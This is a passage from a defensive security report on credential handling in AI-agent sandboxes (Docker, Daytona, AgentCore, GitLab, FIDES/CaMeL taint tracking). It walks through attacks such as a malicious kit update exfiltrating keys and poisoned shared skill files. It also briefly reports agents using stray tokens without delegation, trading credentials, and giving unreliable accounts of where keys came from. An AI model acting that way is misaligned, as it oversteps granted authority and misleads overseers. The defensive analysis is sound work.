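When an application in a Docker sandbox signs in through OAuth, the proxy normally replaces the token in the server's reply with a placeholder before passing the reply on. Docker documents an option called "passthrough" that a kit's author can turn on to skip this replacement, which lets the agent read and copy the real token. A real token also enters the sandbox if the user of a third-party kit signs in through OAuth from inside the sandbox, because the proxy doesn't manage OAuth for those kits.

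An experimental feature called custom secrets handles services that expect the credential somewhere other than a header. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value wherever it appears in a request to an approved destination. Docker writes that the agent never sees the real secret, but a service could return it. For example, if the agent put the placeholder in a comment and the service saved the comment, the agent could read the real value back unless the proxy also masked it in replies.

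For SSH keys, Docker's software instead connects the sandbox to the program on Alice's computer that holds her keys, so code in the sandbox can request signatures but can't copy the keys. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, which summarises an August 2026 article by Docker, explains that malicious code can't steal such a key but can use it while the sandbox is running. The network policy limits this, because an SSH connection needs a rule that names the address and port. To let the agent upload code over SSH, Alice would typically have to add such a rule for the code host, and malicious code could then use her key there too.

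### Designs that put credentials inside

Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes a design that put the user's real API credential inside the sandbox. When someone logged in to a sandbox with Daytona's tools, the software passed the credential to a process there, which kept it in memory. The standard sandbox image also let any user act as administrator without a password, so anyone who could run commands in the sandbox could read the credential and impersonate the account that had launched the sandbox. An outside researcher reported the flaw on April 9, 2026, and Daytona fixed it the same day. Sandboxes built from custom images without administrator rights were not exposed in this way.

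Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, had a similar problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*. The security company BeyondTrust found that a helper for installing software packages did not properly check package names, which allowed command injection. BeyondTrust's researchers ran commands in the sandbox and read temporary credentials for the sandbox's execution role, the set of cloud permissions that the customer had given it. BeyondTrust got around Amazon's first fix, and version 1.18.1 fixed the second flaw.

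The isolation between sandboxes held, but it did not protect the credentials, because they were already available inside the sandbox under attack. The attack required a vulnerable version of the helper, a way to influence the package names, and a sandbox to which the customer had attached a role. BeyondTrust's advice to attach no role when the code doesn't need cloud access is sound, because it removes the credential. BeyondTrust also noted that an intruder's activity could look like the application's normal activity in the cloud logs. An investigator could identify the role from the logs, but would need other evidence to learn that someone had manipulated a package name.

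Lasso Security describes NVIDIA's OpenShell as a runtime that acts as a kind of gateway and puts each sandbox in an isolated pod. Operators write policies that limit where a sandbox can connect, and can change them without changing the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's documentation, OpenShell keeps some credentials at the gateway and puts others in the sandbox's environment. Operators need to know where each credential is kept, because the agent can read any that are in its environment. Kernel-level isolation, which Lasso calls robust, protects the host from the agent but doesn't stop the agent from reading credentials in its own sandbox.

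Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents uses a vault for credentials. How well a vault or any other secret store protects credentials depends on whether it releases them to the sandbox or to a component outside it.

| Arrangement | Where the real credential is | What code in the sandbox can do |
|---|---|---|
| Docker, stored secret | On the developer's computer | Use it through the proxy |
| Docker, SSH key | On the developer's computer | Request signatures while the sandbox runs |
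| Docker, OAuth with passthrough | In the sandbox | Read and copy it |
| Daytona before the April 2026 fix | In the memory of a sandbox process | Read and copy it, given administrator rights |
| AgentCore with an execution role | In the sandbox, for a limited time | Read and copy it |
| OpenShell | At the gateway or in the sandbox's environment | Read and copy those in the environment |

### Agents in automated build pipelines

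Many coding agents run on build servers instead of developers' laptops. These servers run pipelines, which are series of automated jobs that test or publish code, and the jobs often carry the credentials of whoever started them. GitLab runs its pipeline agents inside Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, an isolation tool that checks each request against a list of permitted domains and stops the agent from reading the folder where SSH keys are normally kept.

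But a project can have a setup script that installs software before the agent starts. GitLab warns that this script runs outside the sandbox and can read every variable in the job's environment, including the OAuth token of the user who triggered the job. Someone who can change the script can therefore influence what runs with another user's token.

This would also make the record of use misleading. If Bob changes the setup script and Alice later starts the agent, any request the script sends with Alice's token would look like hers, although Bob wrote the instruction. An investigator could trace the request to Bob only by comparing the request log with the project's history, which would show his change. GitLab reads the configuration only from the project's default branch and recommends that a security reviewer approve every change to it. This is a good safeguard if the reviewer knows that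 the script can read other people's tokens.

GitLab also runs the agent without a sandbox if the job's software image lacks the isolation tool or the job doesn't have permission to create a sandbox. If the permission is missing, the job log contains a warning, but the job may still finish normally. Version 19.6 added a setting that makes such jobs fail instead. GitLab concedes that even this can't guarantee isolation for projects that use their own images or setup scripts, because the check looks only for the tool's program file, and those projects control where that file comes from.

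### CVE-2026-136998

Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that an attacker could take keys from Docker's broker without breaking out of the sandbox. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published on November 30, 2026, after a developer had approved a malicious third-party kit once, a later update to the kit could send the developer's real key to the attacker. Docker released a fix the same day.

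The weakness was a missing authorization check. When a developer approved a kit's request for a credential, Docker's software recorded the service and the domains the developer had agreed to. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that the software never read the list of domains again. It checked only whether an approval existed for the service, then sent the key to whatever domain the current version of the kit specified.

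Kennedy tested this with a dummy Anthropic key and a server on his own machine. He approved a kit that listed only Anthropic's address, then replaced it with a version that listed his server. When he created the next sandbox, no prompt appeared, and the proxy sent the dummy key to his server. The approval still applied even after he deleted the sandbox where he gave it.

Docker's documentation from before the fix was inconsistent. It said the software would ask again if a kit requested domains that the developer had not approved. But it also described the saved approval as only a record, whose presence was enough to authorize the credential. This left the kit's own rules to limit which requests could carry the key, and those rules offer no protection when an attacker writes the kit. The second description is close to what Kennedy found.

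The key leaked without a breach of the sandbox because it was never inside. The proxy has to sit outside the sandbox, with access to both the keys and the network, and here it followed the kit's instructions and sent the key to the wrong place. It was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, since it used the developer's authority over the key but let the kit's author decide where to use it. Kennedy found that a malicious kit could add its own server to the sandbox's allowlist without a prompt, so the network policy did not help either.

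In this case, the file held a correct record of the delegation, stating which credential the developer had approved and for which destinations. Checking the kit's new destination against that record would have been enough to stop the theft, but nothing enforced it. A correct record at PocketOS would also have needed enforcement.

The log recorded that the software had allowed the connection but not that the proxy had added a key, which made the activity look legitimate, as SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) points out. SC Media relays the advice to replace keys if there are signs of suspicious activity. A developer who had run an untrusted kit would do better to replace them even without such signs, because the log may not show any. PCQuest suggests checking the services' own usage and billing records, which might show a thief's requests.

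The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0, which introduced the approval system on September 15, until 0.55.0. Thirteen built-in integrations shared the faulty code, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google. Kennedy tested only the Anthropic integration, and the vulnerability of the other twelve is inferred from the shared code. The Hacker News reported on December 1 that no attacks were known, but a theft would have left only an ordinary log entry, so this is weak evidence that none took place.

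Under the newest version of the standard scoring system, Kennedy rated the flaw's severity 6.9 out of 10 and Docker rated it 5.6, both of which count as medium. They disagreed on whether the basic score should include harm to the account that the stolen key opens. Kennedy's score seems the better guide for developers, because a thief would do most of the damage in that account. For example, a typical developer's GitHub token lets whoever holds it change the developer's repositories.

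According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, version 0.55.0 restricts kits to the destinations the developer approved, with separate approvals for API keys and OAuth. It also treats an approval that lists no destinations as missing. These changes address the flaw, but enforcing destinations doesn't by itself make the log show which credential went into which request.

Five days before the fix, Docker's blog published a guide to testing such protections, Roy and Narang's *AI Agent Governance*. It covers controls on networks, files, credentials and MCP tools, as well as records of policy decisions, but its demonstration tests only the network and file controls. To test the credential control, they would have had to change a kit's destination after approving it and watch where a dummy key went, which is essentially what Kennedy did.

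### Credentials the agent brings itself

A broker can account for the credentials it holds, but not for a key that the agent finds in a project file and uses directly. To block such keys, the proxy would have to check each outgoing request and reject any containing a credential it had not supplied. Docker's documentation describes no such check, but Docker's proxy does overwrite the authentication header, which has a similar effect in the common case where the agent puts the key there.

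Suppose a sandbox may contact GitHub and an issue tracker, and the broker holds only Alice's GitHub token. If the proxy works as Docker describes, it would handle the agent's requests as follows:

| What the agent sends | What the proxy does | Whose authority the request carries |
|---|---|---|
| The placeholder, to GitHub | Replaces it with Alice's token | Alice's |
| A colleague's token in the usual header, to GitHub | Overwrites it with Alice's token | Alice's |
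| A colleague's token in another part of the request, to GitHub | Adds Alice's token and leaves the colleague's in place | Depends on which one GitHub uses |
| A stray key, to the issue tracker | Forwards it unchanged | The key owner's |
| A stray key, to a destination that the policy forbids | Blocks the request | Nobody's |

In Lim and Neo's scenario, if the agent had sent the colleague's token to GitHub in the usual header, the proxy would have replaced it with the agent's own rejected token, and the request would have failed again. This protection is a side effect of how the broker works. The proxy doesn't have to recognise the colleague's token to overwrite it, so the operator might never learn that the agent had tried to use it.

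The protection covers only services that the broker manages. Docker's built-in services don't include Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database. If the PocketOS agent had worked in a Docker sandbox that allowed connections to Railway, and no kit had declared Railway as a service, the proxy would have forwarded the token the agent found. GitLab's sandbox would also have allowed the request if Railway had been a permitted domain, since GitLab describes its network check as a comparison of domains.

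Stray keys are often within reach because the agent needs the project's files. By default, a Docker sandbox works directly on the project folder on the developer's computer, so any key in that folder is also available inside the sandbox. The program around the model can expose such a key even if the model never reads it. Roy and Narang describe a researcher who intercepted traffic from Grok Build, a coding agent, and found that it was uploading whole repositories in the background. Fake secrets the researcher had planted appeared unmasked in the traffic, and the uploads included files the agent had been told not to read. Grok Build's developer had turned off these uploads by July 13, 2026. A broker would not have protected the planted secrets, because they were in the project and not in the broker's store.

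Agents in separate sandboxes can also pass a stray key to each other. @IT explains that Docker's sandboxes share a store of agent skills unless the user disables it, and that an agent in one sandbox can change a skill that an agent in another later loads. If an agent wrote a key into a skill file there, the agent that loaded the skill would have the key, but neither the broker's store nor the user's list of approvals would contain a record of it.

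A stricter proxy could remove every credential it had not supplied. This is practical for services with a few known credential fields, and the proxy could strip all credentials from requests to public package servers. It is much harder for websites, where a password may be one of many fields in a form. The proxy also can't inspect traffic it can't decrypt, such as the contents of an SSH connection. And if a permitted service accepts a credential in an undocumented field, a proxy that checks only known fields would miss it.

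## Tracking secrets through an agent's run

To block a credential that it didn't supply, a proxy must first recognise it as a credential. The simplest method is to look for text shaped like a key, as secret scanners do in repositories. LangWatch's *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* describes a monitoring service that scans records of coding agents' runs this way. The service checks first for known vendors' key formats, then for clues in the surrounding text, and replaces each match with a marker before storing the record.

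Detecting secrets by pattern can both flag harmless text and miss real secrets. Databricks removes AWS secret access keys from its logs, but because these keys have no identifying mark, it warns that it may also remove other random-looking 40-character strings. Edge Delta's *what the model never sees* describes rules that deliberately let some suspicious text through, such as the name of a stored secret, because an agent needs the name to report which secret is misconfigured.

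Patterns are still necessary to catch secrets the software hasn't held before, such as one in an error message from another company's service. *Redacting the secret you didn't know was in the string* points out that software can't register a value it has never held. But a match shows at most who issued a key, not whether Alice delegated it or the agent found it in a colleague's file.

### Sim's registry of resolved secrets

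Sim, the workflow platform, starts from the secrets that its users have stored with it. Suppose Alice stores a payment key under the name STRIPE_KEY and builds a workflow that refers to it by name. According to Sim, each run keeps a registry that works in three stages:

1. **Activation.** When the run replaces the name with the stored value, the registry marks the secret as active. The name appearing somewhere in the workflow is not enough.
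2. **Propagation.** The steps of the workflow receive the real key, and the registry keeps track of it as data passes between them.
3. **Projection.** Before text goes to a model provider or into a log, Sim searches it for the exact value and puts the name in its place.

If the payment service rejects a request and copies the key into its error message, the model receives the message with the name STRIPE_KEY in place of the key. The model can still work on the error, and Alice can see which key to replace. Sim treats the model as untrusted because the model's provider may keep anything sent to it.

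Sim matches only secrets of at least eight characters, because replacing every occurrence of a shorter value would garble ordinary text. According to *Secrets*, part of Sim's product documentation, Sim masks a separate copy for the logs. A workflow that returns a secret can therefore deliver the real value to its caller while the log shows only the secret's name.

According to Sim's *Run logs*, free accounts lose their run logs after 30 days by default, but Sim keeps a separate list of which runs used each secret. Someone who notices a leak months later may therefore still be able to trace it to a run.

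Sim claims that every run records the secrets it actually resolved, but its documentation qualifies this. To find secrets that a program reads directly, Sim scans the code before running it. The scan can list a secret that the code names but never reads, and it misses a secret whose name the code builds at runtime, so an empty list doesn't prove that nobody used the secret. The identity in the list can also mislead, because scheduled runs use a workspace's shared secrets under its billing account.

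The registry covers only secrets that somebody stored in Sim, which is the main gap for an agent that picks up stray keys. A key written directly into a project file never becomes active, so Sim doesn't mask it or list its use.

### Why one key labels everything that follows

Taint tracking doesn't depend on finding the exact value again. It attaches a label to data at the source and passes the label to everything computed from that data. In the version that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply to agents, an output carries the combined labels of all its inputs:

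L(output) = L(x₁) ⊔ L(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ)

The symbol ⊔, called "join", stands for the least restrictive label that respects every input's restrictions. If labels list who may read a document, joining them keeps only the readers who appear on every list. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text that combines the two. When labels list the credentials that the data may reveal, the join includes every credential on any of the lists.

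In an ordinary program, software can apply this rule to each variable separately. But a language model computes each reply from its whole context, and nobody can yet trace precisely which parts it used. Costa and colleagues therefore give each reply the labels of every message in its context.

Suppose an agent reads 20 tool results and writes a message after each one. Result 7 is a settings file containing a key, k, and the other files and pages contain no credentials. Let Rᵢ be the set of credentials in result i, and Cᵢ the label of the context after the agent has read it. Then

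Cᵢ = Cᵢ₋₁ ∪ Rᵢ, with C₀ = ∅.

The label is empty up to C₆ and equals {k} from C₇ to C₂₀, so the agent's first six messages have no label and the other 14 are all labeled {k}, even if the last one reads only "The tests pass".

The tracker can't safely drop the label just because k doesn't appear verbatim in a message. The model could have written k backwards or, if k is a password, described it as the product's name followed by its launch year. Even the choice between two harmless sentences can reveal something about k if the model based that choice on k.

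Deleting result 7 from the context doesn't help either, because messages 7 to 19 are still there and any of them might contain k in another form. The program would have to restore the context as it stood after result 6. Any file the agent has saved in the meantime also carries the label, and so will anything written by an agent that reads that file. Researchers call this spread label creep.

Some methods try to attach fewer labels. Costa and colleagues describe one by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the messages that influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from those alone. If the agent's last message depended only on results 2 and 5, the software could regenerate it from those two and leave off k's label.

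*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) instead gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1 and records which event produced the data and when. The paper tracks text that an attacker may have written, but an investigator also needs a source and a time to reconstruct a credential's path. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much information an output contains about an input. These labels suit long documents better than keys, since a message could reveal almost nothing about a large file and still contain the whole key.

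### CaMeL, FIDES and their cost in completed tasks

Another way to limit label creep is to keep labelled data out of the main model's context. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, a planning model writes a Python program to carry out the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that the software running the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call. In the example with 20 results, each result would go into its own variable, and only the variable holding result 7 and anything computed from it would carry k's label.

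FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, hides data only when showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. The hidden data is stored in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool by name without reading the contents. The planning model can also have an isolated model answer a question about the contents. FIDES labels the answer with the answer's type, so a policy can accept a yes or no while refusing free text. For secrets, the policy would also have to limit the number of questions, since 128 yes-or-no answers are enough to convey a 128-bit key.

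Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
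| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the checks on, the basic agent's average score across the four environments fell from about 84% to 42%, while FIDES reached 50%. But the checks stopped every attack, whereas 152 had succeeded against the unprotected agent. These counts leave out attacks that the benchmark had wrongly scored as successes.

Costa and colleagues call the loss of utility modest, which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 84% to 50%. The description better fits their results with o1, a stronger reasoning model. With the checks off, FIDES did only 6.3% worse than the basic agent on o1, compared with 23.7 percentage points worse on GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may well lose less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of utility as "comparatively modest" and says it should shrink as models get better at planning and writing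 code.

These results are only indirect evidence about tracking credentials, because both systems were built mainly to stop prompt injection. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes the usual goal of such systems as keeping untrusted data from influencing privileged actions. In the FIDES experiments, variables hid untrusted data but not confidential data. The experimenters also labeled as untrusted every field that one of the benchmark's attacks used.

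A stray key has no such label. *Parallax* (2026) would label anything an agent reads from a file classified as containing credentials, and block it from being sent to the outside network, however many steps later. But somebody has to classify the file first, and the PocketOS token was in a file unrelated to the agent's task. A practical tracker would therefore need to recognize keys by their patterns as they enter the run, so that it could label keys nobody had registered.

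*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which builds on FIDES, assumes that the planning model is trustworthy. That assumption doesn't suit a case like PocketOS, where no attacker was involved and the model decided to use the token. FIDES can already require that the recipient of a message come from trusted data, even if the message doesn't. An operator could similarly require every credential in a request to carry a label naming the person who delegated it, a policy that might have caught the model's use of the token.

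Later work focuses on when to remove labels. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated systems of agents and found that how much utility they lose depends strongly on how the agents are connected, with rank correlations as high as 0.96. Better design reduced the loss but could not eliminate it, so the paper concludes that such systems also need declassification, the authorised removal of a label.

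*Agent libOS* (2026) makes each such release valid once, for one exact piece of data and one destination. That would let Alice approve the message "The tests pass" without approving anything else the agent has written since it read k. If text contains the key itself, software can declassify the text automatically by replacing the key's value with its name, as Sim does. A summary that might describe the key is harder to declassify, and a person would probably have to read it.

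### A provenance record for one credential

Labels show which data may contain a credential. An operator also needs a record for each credential to answer the four questions about its origin. The tracker creates this record when the credential first appears and updates it at every use.

The record shouldn't contain the credential itself, or the log would become another place to steal it from. Databricks replaces AWS access key IDs with a label and a short hash, so that a reader can tell when two log entries refer to the same one. For passwords, an ordinary hash is risky, because anyone who obtains the log can hash likely passwords and look for a match. A keyed fingerprint avoids this:

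fingerprint = HMAC(F, credential)

F is a key that only the logging system holds. The same credential always produces the same fingerprint, but nobody can test guesses at the credential without F. But two companies with different keys can't compare their logs directly. OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered they held the same stolen credentials when they matched the values. With keyed fingerprints, one company would have had to compute the other's fingerprints.

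Suppose the test agent receives a token for reading Alice's "shop" repository at 10:00. At 10:07 it opens a settings file there and finds an API key for the company's issue tracker. The two records might look like this:

| Field | Issued token | Found key |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 7c1e… | 42ab… |
| Issuer | The company's authorization server | The issue tracker, judging by the key's format |
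| Intended holder | The test agent | Empty |
| Scope | Read files in "shop" | Empty |
| Expiry | 10:30 | Empty |
| Delegator | Alice, through the coding agent | Empty |
| Path of arrival | From the authorization server by token exchange, 10:00 | From a settings file in "shop", 10:07; earlier steps unknown |
| Uses | Read three files, 10:01; read the test log, 10:05 | Listed open tickets, 10:08 |

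The authorization server can supply nearly everything in the middle column, because it created the token for this purpose. For the found key, the tracker can fill in only what it observed and what the key's format suggests. The issue tracker's administrators could look up the key's account, scope and expiry date. The repository's history could show who added the settings file, so the operator could ask that person.

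None of this would identify the delegator, because an unrecorded delegation looks the same as no delegation. A cautious operator would have the proxy refuse the request in both cases. This would sometimes block a key that a developer had deliberately put in the settings file, until the developer recorded the delegation.

The list of uses covers only requests that passed through the operator's systems. A credential broker's log is a good source for these. The issuer's log covers every request made with the key but doesn't distinguish between holders. A request that appears only in the issuer's log suggests that another copy of the key is in use. METR might have noticed the theft of its API key sooner if it had been able to compare the two, since the attacker's requests would not have appeared in its own records.

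### What defeats tracking

Trackers that search for an exact value miss copies in any other form. Sim's documentation lists encoded, hashed and fragmented values among those Sim won't catch. A program can also print a key one character at a time, so that no piece of the output matches the key. According to the documentation, no software can determine for every program whether it will do this.

*Improving a Coding Agent Harness*, a series of posts about a home-made agent, describes a test that shows how easily this gap goes unnoticed. The agent was asked to print its own file of secrets, and the software replaced the value in the output. A search of every session file and log for the original text found nothing. But the search could find only exact copies, which are also the only ones the software removes.

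Taint labels can survive encoding because they follow the data even when its characters change, but they depend on knowing what each tool can read. Costa and colleagues give a tool's result the labels of everything the tool might have read. If a command line has access to the whole machine, even the output of a command that only prints the date would carry the labels of every secret on that machine. An operator who narrows the labels to make them useful risks missing a real copy of a secret.

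Labels also don't cover what an observer can infer from an agent's choices. If an agent contacts one public website when a password starts with a letter and another when it starts with a digit, each request can be free of labelled data and still reveal which kind of character comes first. Costa and colleagues accept this gap, arguing that closing it would essentially mean forbidding publicly visible actions after an agent has read anything secret.

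Labels can also be lost during long runs. When an agent's context fills up, the surrounding program may replace older messages with a summary. Under the join rule, the summary should carry the labels of everything it summarises, but a program that starts a new context from plain text will drop them. Exact matching would still catch a key quoted in full in the summary, but not one described in words.

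Secrets can also pass from one run to the next through stored data. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes labelling everything an agent writes to its memory, and Sim stores an encrypted record of origin alongside files, tables and memory. Sim withholds anything a run is about to send out if it can't establish its history. But it lets a run read older stored data of unknown history and adds an entry to an audit log, because refusing would lock customers out of their own files. This is a sensible compromise for a business tool, but it allows an unlabelled secret into a new run.

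Most labels are lost when a secret leaves the system that labeled it. If an agent writes a key into a ticket on an outside service, the service stores it as plain text, so the next agent to read the ticket gets the key without its label. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes multi-CaMeL, which passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. This works only if every agent uses those channels, and the agents that traded credentials on OpenAI's package server used a channel that nobody had planned.

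Finally, an agent may obtain a credential where nothing is recording, for example on an outside machine it has broken into. The operator's record would then show the agent using the credential, with no earlier entry for receiving it. That is still worth an alarm, although the record can't show where the credential came from.

### What an agent's own account is worth

An operator with an incomplete record may ask the agent where it got a key. The answer can be a useful lead, but it is weaker evidence than a log, as was the PocketOS agent's explanation of the deletion. The model's context may no longer include the step where the agent got the key. An injected instruction can change the answer, and a model with no record of the real source may give a plausible one instead.

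SecretSpec, a tool for managing secrets, by default requires coding agents to state a reason before it gives them a secret. In its example, SecretSpec refuses Claude Code's first request, then accepts a second one explaining that the agent wants to run the test suite before opening a pull request. The audit log records both attempts. This is good evidence that the agent asked for the secret and gave that reason, but not that the reason was true. To check the reason, someone would have to compare it with what the agent ran next.

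A claim about origin can be checked in much the same way, against a log that the agent didn't write and can't change:

| What the agent claims | Log to check | What would contradict the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice gave me the key in this conversation" | Her messages, searched by fingerprint | The fingerprint appears in none of them |
| "I got it from the secret store" | The store's access log | The store released nothing to this agent before the first use |
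| "It was in the project's settings file" | The tool results and the file's history | The version that the agent read didn't contain the key |
| "Another agent sent it to me" | Both agents' messages | The other agent never sent it |
| "The server issued it to me" | The issuer's log | The issuer has no record of the token |

For a secret store on AWS, the access log would be CloudTrail, which records requests to AWS services. AWS recommends monitoring CloudTrail even when a tool keeps secrets out of agents' contexts, because it considers the tool a best-effort defence that an agent could evade.

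For most of these checks, the most useful log is a complete copy of what entered the agent's context, with a fingerprint for each credential. If the agent claims that Alice sent it the issue tracker's key, but the fingerprint first appears in the settings file at 10:07, the claim is almost certainly wrong. If the fingerprint appears in one of her messages, the log confirms how the key arrived, but someone would have to ask Alice whether she meant the agent to use it or had pasted it along with something else.
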